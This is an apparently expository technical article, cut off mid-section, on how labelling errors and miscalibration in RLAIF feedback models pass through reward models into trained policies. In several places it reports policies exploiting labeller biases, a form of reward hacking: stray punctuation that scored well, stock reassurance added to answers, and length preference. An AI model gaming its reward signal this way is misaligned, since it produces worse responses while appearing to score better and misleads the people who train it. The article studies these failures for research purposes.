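# Accuracy and calibration of the feedback model in RLAIF, and how its errors affect the trained policy

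## How an AI model's judgements become a trained policy

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, the labeller, judges the responses of another, the policy. Training then shifts the policy towards responses that the labeller rates highly. RLAIF is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators judge the responses. Most of the training process is the same in both.

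RLAIF began at the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons) but took all its harmlessness labels from a language model (182,831 comparisons). Instead of relying on annotators' taste, the model judged each harmlessness comparison by one of 16 short written principles, drawn at random. At Google, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared policies trained only on AI labels with policies trained on human labels. Cost was a large part of the appeal. The paper estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost about 6 US cents with AI, at 2023 prices, and 67 cents with a human.

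### One pair of summaries, from label to policy

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. The policy started as a small language model already fine-tuned on example summaries. In one post, the writer fears that a girlfriend they met online about six months ago will fall for someone else once she starts college. Of two summaries of this post, Summary A says roughly that, while Summary B is garbled and attributes the writer's insecurity to a "lack of college graduation".

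The developer usually samples both responses in a pair from the policy itself, using the same prompt. Bai and colleagues did this so that the reward model, which is trained later, would learn from the kind of text it would have to score. Lee and colleagues instead took their summaries from an existing collection of 92,000 comparisons.

Next the labeller, a much larger model, receives a definition of a good summary, the post and both candidates. It writes a short rationale, and then the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2". For this pair, the rationale favoured A. It was partly wrong, because it criticised B for saying that the girlfriend had graduated, which B does not say. The error does not appear in the data because the pipeline keeps only the verdict.

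The verdict is a pair of probabilities. (The numbers from here on are illustrative.) Suppose the prompt shows B first and A second, and the labeller gives the token "2" a log-probability of −0.55 and the token "1" one of −0.96. Exponentiating both and dividing each by their sum (the softmax) gives A a probability of 0.60. With the order reversed, the same labeller gives A 0.80. The summaries are the same, so the gap comes from the order alone. Lee and colleagues average the two runs, which here gives A a soft label of 0.70, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

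A few tens of thousands of such labels then go into a reward model, which learns to give any single response a score. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x, y_A) - r_\phi(x, y_B)$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the summaries, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. With a soft label $p$ for A, training minimizes, on average over all pairs,

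$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

For $p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, a score gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the reward model already scores A two points higher, training on this label narrows the gap. A hard label ($p = 1$) leaves only the first term of the loss, which keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so training on that label alone would keep widening the gap. Other data limits this growth. If similar pairs have seven hard labels one way and three the other, the model again settles near 0.85.

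In the last step the policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely. Lee and colleagues' objective, to be maximized, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(1-\beta)\, r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible summary of $x$. The first term is the policy's average reward over summaries $y$ that it generates. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over those same summaries, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, so it grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. Lee and colleagues used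 0.05.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty will find odd text that scores well. The penalty does not always prevent this. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, and suspected that the reward model gave these higher scores. They removed the stray characters before showing the summaries to human evaluators.

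The labeller's 0.70 preference for A over B affects the policy only through how the reward model scores similar text. The objective has a known optimum, in which the probability of each response is its starting probability times $\exp\big((1-\beta)\,r_\phi/\beta\big)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 0.05$ the multiplier on the reward is 19, so a score gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by about ten million. At $\beta = 0.5$ the same gap would multiply them by 7/3, which equals the labeller's own odds. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, but they can still turn a weak preference into a near-certainty, whether the preference was right or wrong.

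### Shorter routes from judgement to policy

Direct RLAIF, also from Lee and colleagues, is one of several variants that skip parts of this pipeline. It removes the reward model, because a reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and the policy's responses become less like those as training continues. Instead, the labeller rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average score, $\sum_i i\,P(i)$, weighted by the probabilities of the ten score tokens and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the labeller puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36. The labeller is a judge here, since its score is the reward. The developer pays for a call to it on every response in training, and its quirks reach the policy without a reward model to average them first.

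Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, also has no separate reward model, and in its basic form the policy writes nothing new during training. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, with $\Delta$ replaced by

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_A|x)}{\pi_0(y_A|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_B|x)}{\pi_0(y_B|x)}\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number that again sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. Training makes A more likely relative to B than it was at the start, and with a soft label of 0.7 the target for the bracket is $0.85/\beta$. The labels cover a fixed set of responses, so they cannot include a labeller's mistakes about text that the policy only later learns to write.

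Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the common choice when a judge scores responses during training. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the judge scores all of them, and each response counts as good or bad relative to its group. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives a response's advantage, meaning the weight with which training pushes it up or down, as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four summaries score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are about 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −1.6. If the judge scores every response too high by the same amount, the advantages don't change, because subtracting the mean removes the error. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and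 −1.4, so a difference that may be pure noise affects the policy about as much as a real one. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, leave out the division for this kind of reason. Their judge's score is a probability that the answer is correct, and they want it to enter training on its own scale.

### Model-based judging in 2025 and 2026

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, have largely replaced the single question "which is better?" *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research assistant using a judge that scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which the judge answers Yes or No on each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. Judging criteria separately makes each judgement more concrete, but it also gives the policy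 a checklist it can optimise for. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore rewards a response by the share of comparisons it wins against others in its group, which leaves the policy no absolute score to drive up.

Developers of large models have moved towards letting the policy judge itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a limited version, in which the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting over several of its own judgements. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek's next step, a specialized judge that states criteria suited to the query, weighs them, and gives a score from 1 to 10. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had dropped conventional reward models for tasks that a rule or a test cannot check. The policy itself judges answers to these tasks using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both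 to judge and to answer. DeepSeek credits this design with "highly robust scoring" and a much smaller need for human annotation.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took a similar path with *Kimi K2* (2025), which ranks its own responses in pairs against several sets of rubrics, one of them designed specifically to block reward hacking. A model that judges itself may miss the same mistakes in grading that it makes in writing. To address this, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks whose results a program can check, expecting the improvement in judgement to carry over to essays and advice. For the successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor describe a judge that writes its own rubric and then ranks candidate responses through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They also point out that none of these DeepSeek and Kimi reports covers whether the judge's scores are calibrated,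 meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a smaller project on software engineering, provides some evidence on self-judging. Every ten training steps, it compared the policy's verdicts on 200 pairs with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1 (where 1 is perfect) and slipped at later checkpoints, while the policy kept improving. This agreement is moderate, and nobody had established that Kimi K2.5's verdicts were correct.

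### What counts as an error

Accuracy has to be measured against a reference. Lee and colleagues define it as the share of response pairs on which the AI labeller and the human annotator prefer the same response. This measure ignores confidence, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 count equally.

When an AI labeller is scored against one human per pair, part of its measured error is the human's. Annotators of these summaries agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time. If each annotator picked the truly better summary 75% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a flawless labeller would score 75% against single annotators and 84% against the majority vote of three, with the shortfall due entirely to annotator error. For questions of taste, it is unclear whether a truly better summary exists, and if none does, a majority vote is only a more stable target than one person's choice.

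An answer key avoids this problem, which is why so much of the careful work uses mathematics problems. It is still a narrow standard, since a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Written principles apply more widely. One of Bai and colleagues' principles asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, and a labeller can apply that to almost anything. But somebody has to decide what the principle implies in each case before accuracy can be measured, and Bai and colleagues ended up testing labellers on 438 comparisons of their own. Because these standards differ so much, an accuracy figure is of little use unless it is reported with the one used.

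Two labellers with the same accuracy can also do very different damage to the policy, depending on which labels they get wrong. Random errors don't depend on anything about a response except its true quality. Lee and colleagues give an example that comes close, in which a labeller compared two summaries of a post about adopted kittens with a parasite. Only one summary named the parasite, and the labeller chose it when it wrote its most likely rationale. When the researchers sampled a rationale with more randomness, the labeller attributed the detail to the other summary and chose that one instead. Another sample might have led to the opposite choice, and over many pairs such errors tend to cancel out.

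Systematic errors do not cancel out, because they depend on some property of the prompt or the response. The smallest labeller that Lee and colleagues tested chose the same position in 56% of pairs when they swapped the order of the responses, nearly always the second. The policy cannot exploit this large bias, because it does not control where its response appears in the labeller's prompt. But if a labeller favours long answers, the policy can exploit that by writing longer ones.

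A systematic error of this second sort is exploitable if it favours bad responses, because the policy can learn to trigger it. When Bai and colleagues trained too long, their assistant began adding stock reassurance to its answers to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Presumably such warmth had been a fair sign of a harmless answer among the responses the labeller first compared, but stopped being one once the policy could produce it at will. This is overoptimization, training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better responses. For judges that pass or fail one response at a time, rewarding a bad response is a false positive and failing to reward a good one is a false negative, so exploitable errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

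Labelling errors matter through their effect on the trained policy, and the steps in between can shrink or magnify them. Accuracy measured before training may even mislead, since the less accurate reward model gave the better policy in one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons. Accuracy also changes as the policy changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on medical answers that two judges graded against physicians' criteria. One judge was from the same family as the judge used in training, and the other was from a different developer. Before training, the related judge passed the answer and the outside judge failed it on 27.5% of the criteria. After training against a rubric, the figure rose to between 44% and 46%, even though the related judge was the same model and only the answers had changed.

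## What a calibrated preference label is

A soft label of 0.70 for Summary A names a winner and also states how often verdicts of that strength should turn out right. Accuracy checks the winner, and calibration checks the number. The most widely used definition is that of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*:

$$P\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

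Here $\hat{Y}$ is the response the labeller picks, $Y$ is the preferred response in the reference, and $\hat{P}$ is the probability the labeller assigns to its pick. If the labeller is calibrated, 70% of the picks to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 should match the reference.

A labeller can meet this definition and still be useless. If the order of the responses is random, the first one wins half the time, so a labeller that gives every pair 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a weather forecast repeating the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated the probabilities are. In RLAIF, a label of 0.5 on every pair sets a target score gap of zero, so the reward model learns to score all text alike. Similarly, if a judge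 gives every maths answer the overall pass rate, all the answers in a GRPO group get the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

### Three scores on ten labels

Expected calibration error sorts the labels into bins by their stated probability and compares, in each bin, the average statement with what happened. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the labeller gives the first response of pair $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the reference prefers that response and 0 if it does not. With $n$ labels in bins $B_1, B_2, \dots$,

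$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\big|,$$

where $\bar{y}_m$ and $\bar{p}_m$ are the averages within bin $m$. The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they score each label separately and then average:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for all three. As an example, suppose three invented labellers each estimate the probability that the reference prefers the first response in ten pairs, and the reference prefers it in five. Constant always gives 0.5. Calibrated gives 0.8 on five pairs, where the reference prefers the first response in four, and 0.2 on the other five, where the reference prefers it in one. Overconfident favours the same responses as Calibrated but gives 0.99 and 0.01.

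| Labeller | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% (a guess) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Constant and Calibrated have the same ECE, and Calibrated and Overconfident have the same accuracy. Log loss and the Brier score both rank Calibrated first, but they differ on second place. Log loss ranks Overconfident below Constant, whose labels carry no information, because Overconfident's two mistakes each have a loss of 4.6. The Brier score ranks Overconfident second because the penalty for a mistake is at most 1, so the two mistakes don't outweigh its eight correct labels.

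The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating its real belief. Statisticians developed such rules into a systematic way of assessing forecasts in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the first response really wins with frequency $q$ and the labeller states $p$, the expected score is

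$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the price of miscalibration, and $q(1-q)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the statement is right. For Overconfident they come to 0.036 and 0.16. Constant pays nothing for miscalibration but 0.25 for uncertainty, because it never separates the pairs that the first response usually wins from those that it usually loses.

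Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. Under the plain distance $|p - y|$, a labeller whose own estimate is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 if it states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states 1, so it scores better by exaggerating. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, since Constant gets a perfect result. It is also noisy on small samples. A labeller whose statements of 0.8 and 0.2 were exactly right in the long run would have an ECE of zero on these ten pairs only about 17% of the time. For such reasons, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but compare judges on the Brier score and log loss.

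The reward model is trained with log loss. Because log loss is strictly proper, the reward model minimizes its expected loss by reproducing the frequencies in its labels, even if they are wrong.

### What the probability refers to

Suppose half of all readers prefer a short summary of a post and half prefer a detailed one. A labeller with this information gives the pair 0.5. It also gives 0.5 to a pair of answers to a hard chemistry question when one is right but it cannot determine which. More knowledge would move the chemistry label to nearly 0 or 1 but would not change the summary label.

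*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the label as the share of a chosen population that prefers a response, so it depends on whose preferences count. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge decides whether a single response's final answer is correct, and its probability is the chance that an answer key would agree. A preference label in RLAIF often mixes these two quantities, because a question like "which summary is better?" is partly about taste and partly about fact.

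A labeller can look badly calibrated only because it is scored against a different quantity from the one it estimates. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every pair, and the labeller outputs 0.70 for A, which is exactly that share. If each pair is scored against one randomly chosen person's preference, the labeller's ECE tends to zero as the number of pairs grows. If each pair is scored against the majority vote, which is always A, its ECE is 0.30.

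*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this with real data. In the dataset it used, 100 people judged how the two sentences in each of about 1,500 pairs were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. An oracle that stated the exact human proportions got an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, while RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 0.14. A standard correction lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human proportions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. So a labeller can have a low ECE and still misstate how divided people are on particular questions.

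*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) keeps the bins of ECE but replaces the win frequency in each bin with the average soft label, such as the share of votes. This works when several people have judged each pair. If each pair has only one human verdict, ordinary ECE is still a fair test of whether the predicted share of votes is calibrated, as long as the verdicts haven't been replaced with a consensus.

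### From a label to the policy's odds

A label's number matters because training carries it through to the policy. The label of 0.70 for Summary A set a target score gap of 0.85, and in general a label $p$ sets a target of $\Delta = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Take the usual form of the training objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. (Lee and colleagues' weighting of 0.05 amounts to $\beta = 1/19$ in this form.) The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, so at the target gap the odds of A over B become

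$$\frac{\pi^*(y_A|x)}{\pi^*(y_B|x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_A|x)}{\pi_0(y_B|x)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta} = \frac{\pi_0(y_A|x)}{\pi_0(y_B|x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows the last factor, the number by which training multiplies the starting odds of A over B.

| Label for A | Target score gap | Multiplier at β = 1 | Multiplier at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
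| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4,800 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 1 million |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

At $\beta = 1$, an overconfident labeller does obvious damage. If the correct probability that A is preferred is 0.7 and the labeller gives 0.99, the odds of A over B come out about 42 times too high. But developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper calculates that at $\beta = 0.1$, a response that 80% of people prefer ends up with 99.9999% of the probability if both responses started equally likely.

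Whether that is harmful depends on what the 0.8 refers to. If it is the share of people who prefer A, the policy has almost eliminated the view of one person in five. If it is the chance that A is correct, always giving A is the best available choice because it is right 80% of the time. A policy that gave A 80% of the time and B otherwise would be right only 68% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this for noisy data, where exaggerating the majority works like taking a vote.

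Even at a small $\beta$, the size of the label matters as well as which response it favors, because whole texts rarely start out about equally likely. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If each token of a 50-token summary is 10% less likely than those of its rival, the summary starts at odds of about 194 to 1 against. At $\beta = 0.1$, a label of 0.6 in its favor still leaves it behind, at 3 to 1 against, while a label of 0.7 puts it ahead by 25 to 1.

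Large starting gaps of this kind are common. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of responses from two small language models. The starting model's preference between the responses in a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's was often in between. They suspect that differences in response length are the cause. The label's strength, and therefore its calibration, helps determine which of the starting model's habits training can overturn.

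The multipliers hold for an ideal reward model and a fully optimised policy, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on either.

### Soft labels and two kinds of hard label

A developer can turn a model's soft labels into hard labels in two very different ways. One is to draw the winner at random using the model's probabilities, so that a pair with probability 0.7 for A is labelled A seven times in ten. The other is to pick the more likely winner every time, so that the same pair is always labelled A.

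The slope of the reward model's loss with respect to the score gap has a simple form. For a soft label $p$ it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p,$$

which is zero once the reward model's own probability equals the label. A hard label $y$, either 0 or 1, gives $\sigma(\Delta) - y$. If $y$ is 1 with probability $p$, the average of this slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$ again. The gradient for the model's parameters is this slope multiplied by quantities that do not involve the label, so its expected value is the same too. Sampled hard labels therefore teach the same thing as soft labels on average. They add noise, with variance $p(1-p)$, or 0.21 for a label of 0.7, and more data averages that out. With few pairs, a large reward model may instead memorise the accidents of the draw.

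If a label only names the likelier winner, the loss has a slope of $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$ whenever $p$ is above a half, so a pair at 0.51 widens the gap as strongly as one at 0.99. Mixed verdicts on similar pairs would limit this, but a labeller that leans slightly towards long answers on every pair produces none, so training turns its slight preference into a strong one. Li and colleagues use scoring rules to make the related point that when people disagree at all, a judge that can output only 0 or 1 scores strictly worse than one that gives the true share of people who prefer each answer.

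Human preference data usually consists of hard labels, but these resemble sampled labels because each judge is drawn from a population. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, the label matches the minority's verdict 30% of the time. A language model that always outputs its more likely verdict doesn't vary in this way, so replacing human hard labels with the model's keeps the data format but loses the information about how evenly people split on each pair.

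### What calibration requires of a labeller

The preference probability must not depend on the order of the options. Lee and colleagues average over both orders, which guarantees that the probabilities of A and B add up to one however the developer lists them, but does not make them correct. If a labeller always gives 0.95 to the response listed first, its average is 0.5, the same as for a real tie.

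A labeller also has to be calibrated within each kind of prompt and response. The formal definition groups labels only by their stated probability, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a labeller assigns a probability of 0.8 to many of its picks, and is right 70% of the time when it picks the longer response and 90% when it picks the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, these picks add nothing to its ECE. But the labeller still overrates length, which the policy can exploit. The same can happen across subjects. Among answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored above 0.9, 94% were right on a test of general academic knowledge and 74% on programming.

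Correcting the numbers takes labelled data, meaning examples for which the reference verdict is known. The usual method for two options is Platt scaling. It takes the log-odds of the raw probability, $z = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and replaces $p$ with

$$q = \sigma(az + b).$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise log loss on the labelled examples, without changing the labeller. An $a$ below 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both numbers on 1,024 answers to maths problems. For their own judge they got $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, which turns a raw 0.90 into 0.85. For an ordinary judge built on the same language model they got $a = 0.72$ and $b = -0.80$, which turns a raw 0.90 into 0.69.

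For labels that compare two responses, $b$ should be zero, because swapping the responses turns $z$ into $-z$, and the two corrected probabilities add up to one only if $b = 0$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this special case of Platt scaling as temperature scaling. It never changes which response wins. With $a = 0.30$, it would turn Overconfident from the ten-label example into Calibrated, moving 0.99 to 0.80. The two wrong verdicts would remain wrong, but at $\beta = 1$ each would multiply the odds of the worse response by 4 instead of 99.

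A correction with two parameters cannot repair a bias towards length or a weakness in one subject, because it treats all labels of 0.9 alike. It also goes out of date as the policy changes. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as those the model will meet later, but reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because it is meant to change what the policy writes. The labels have to stay calibrated on the policy's later outputs, and checking this requires fresh reference verdicts on those outputs. With the same $a$ and $b$ as before, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 on problems that their policy mostly failed, while 17% of the answers were right.

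### KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update

There is a more ambitious argument for calibrated rewards, which starts from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule turns a prior belief into a posterior one by multiplying it by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The optimal policy has the same shape:

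$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\underbrace{\pi_0(y|x)}_{\text{prior}}\;\underbrace{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}_{\text{evidence}},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The training objective can then be rewritten exactly as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy being trained, maximising reward minus penalty is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. Korbak and colleagues used it to explain why the penalty works. Without the penalty, the optimal model would produce only its highest-scoring text. Agnihotri and Kapoor go further and say that calibration makes training with a KL penalty "a principled Bayesian update".

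The algebra alone does not support that step, because any reward, even one with its sign reversed, gives a prior multiplied by some factor. The update follows Bayes' rule only if $\exp(r/\beta)$ is proportional to the actual probability of the evidence given the response. If the evidence is "this answer is correct" and a calibrated judge puts its probability at $q$, then $r/\beta$ must equal $\log q$, up to a constant.

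Agnihotri and Kapoor instead train with $q$ itself as the reward and $\beta = 0.001$. Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of an answer with $q = 0.9$ against one with $q = 0.8$ by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The optimum of their objective multiplies those odds by $e^{100}$, roughly $10^{43}$. After a hundred training steps the policy is still far from that optimum, and it did improve, but the Bayesian argument can't explain the improvement.

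With pairwise labels, the update has the right form at $\beta = 1$, where the label's odds multiply the starting odds. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy counts the evidence more than once. At $\beta = 0.1$, it treats a single label of 0.7 like ten independent observations that all point the same way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes how a strong penalty (large $\beta$) gives a modest update, while a weak one (small $\beta$) leads the policy to treat the evidence as absolute truth.

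Even at $\beta = 1$, the starting policy has to be a sensible prior. Xiao and colleagues point out that the trained policy matches the reward model's preferences only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model has no preference between responses. A prior should count in a Bayesian update, but a language model's prior reflects how common a phrasing is as well as how good it is, and it may draw on the same knowledge as the labeller. Suppose a model favours A by 70 to 30 before training and then, acting as its own labeller, gives A a 0.7 probability of being the better response. The update raises A to 84%, although the label added no new information.

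Real training also stops early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at the same distance from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not yet explain how reward grows with that distance during training. The account is still useful because it separates two failures, aiming at the wrong distribution and failing to reach the right one, and calibration helps only with the first.

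### When only the ranking matters

Some ways of using a reward depend only on the order in which it ranks the responses. Platt scaling makes no difference in these cases, because it preserves the order when $a$ is positive. Training to the optimum with no penalty is one example. Xiao and colleagues observe that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, the policy will produce only the first. Another example is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.9. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses both best-of-N sampling and KL-penalised training as ways of shifting the starting model's output towards high-reward text.

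GRPO lies in between. With two responses in a group and division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the scores. In larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores also matters. Without the division, the absolute size of the gaps between scores matters too, which is useful when all the answers are equally good. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups. In such groups, a judge that gives all eight nearly the same probability leaves the policy almost unchanged, while one with scattered scores pushes it in arbitrary directions.

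The size of the scores matters most when training adds several of them together, as it does with a rubric. Suppose two criteria, factual accuracy and tone, have equal weight. Response X gets 0.7 and 0.4, response Y gets 0.5 and 0.5, and X wins by 1.1 to 1.0. If the judge is overconfident about tone and gives X 0.2 instead of 0.4, Y wins by 1.0 to 0.9, even though the order on each criterion is the same.

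## What theory says about errors passing from labels to policy

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a labeller reverses its verdict with probability $\varepsilon$ on every pair, whatever the responses contain. If readers prefer response A with probability $p$, the hard label names A with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

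Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so a reward model with enough labels still ranks the two responses correctly. But the gap between their scores shrinks. With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 68% of the labels are for A, and the target score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of A by 2.1 instead of 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 1,900 instead of a million, which in most cases is still enough to make the policy strongly favour A.

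Flipped labels shrink the score gap most when the preference is strong. At the same flip rate, a preference of 0.6 keeps 59% of its score gap, while a preference of 0.99 keeps only 29%. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe training on noisy labels as equivalent to training on clean labels, with each example weighted by the ratio of its label's probability under noisy labelling to its probability under clean labelling. For a pair with a preference of 0.99, a label favouring the less preferred response has a weight of about 21.

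Even purely random flips also break the Bradley-Terry pattern. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 94% of the time. Flips at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ change these rates to 68%, 68% and 76%. But a 68% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.75, and two such gaps imply that A beats C 82% of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates, so the reward model can only approximate them. In this example, the fitted scores still rank A, B and C correctly.

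Random errors mainly cost data. Suppose the labeller judges $n$ similar pairs. The share of labels naming A has mean $\tilde p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)/n}$. Placing the mean two standard deviations above one half takes

$$n = \frac{4\,\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

labels. For $p = 0.8$, that is about 7 without flips and 27 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. When the two responses are close in quality, $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ is near one quarter with or without flips, so the cost grows simply as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That is 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

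Real labelling errors are not all random, so nobody would want to train a policy on a very inaccurate labeller, even a cheap one. If all errors were random, such a labeller could be good value. Lee and colleagues price a human label at 67 cents and an AI label at 6 cents. If the human picks the better summary 75% of the time, an AI labeller with purely random errors would need an accuracy of only 57.5% to provide as much information per dollar.

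### False positives and false negatives

A judge that passes or fails single responses can err at two different rates. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let FPR and FNR be the rates of false positives and false negatives. If errors depend only on $c$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid c] = \mathrm{FPR} + (1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR})\,c.$$

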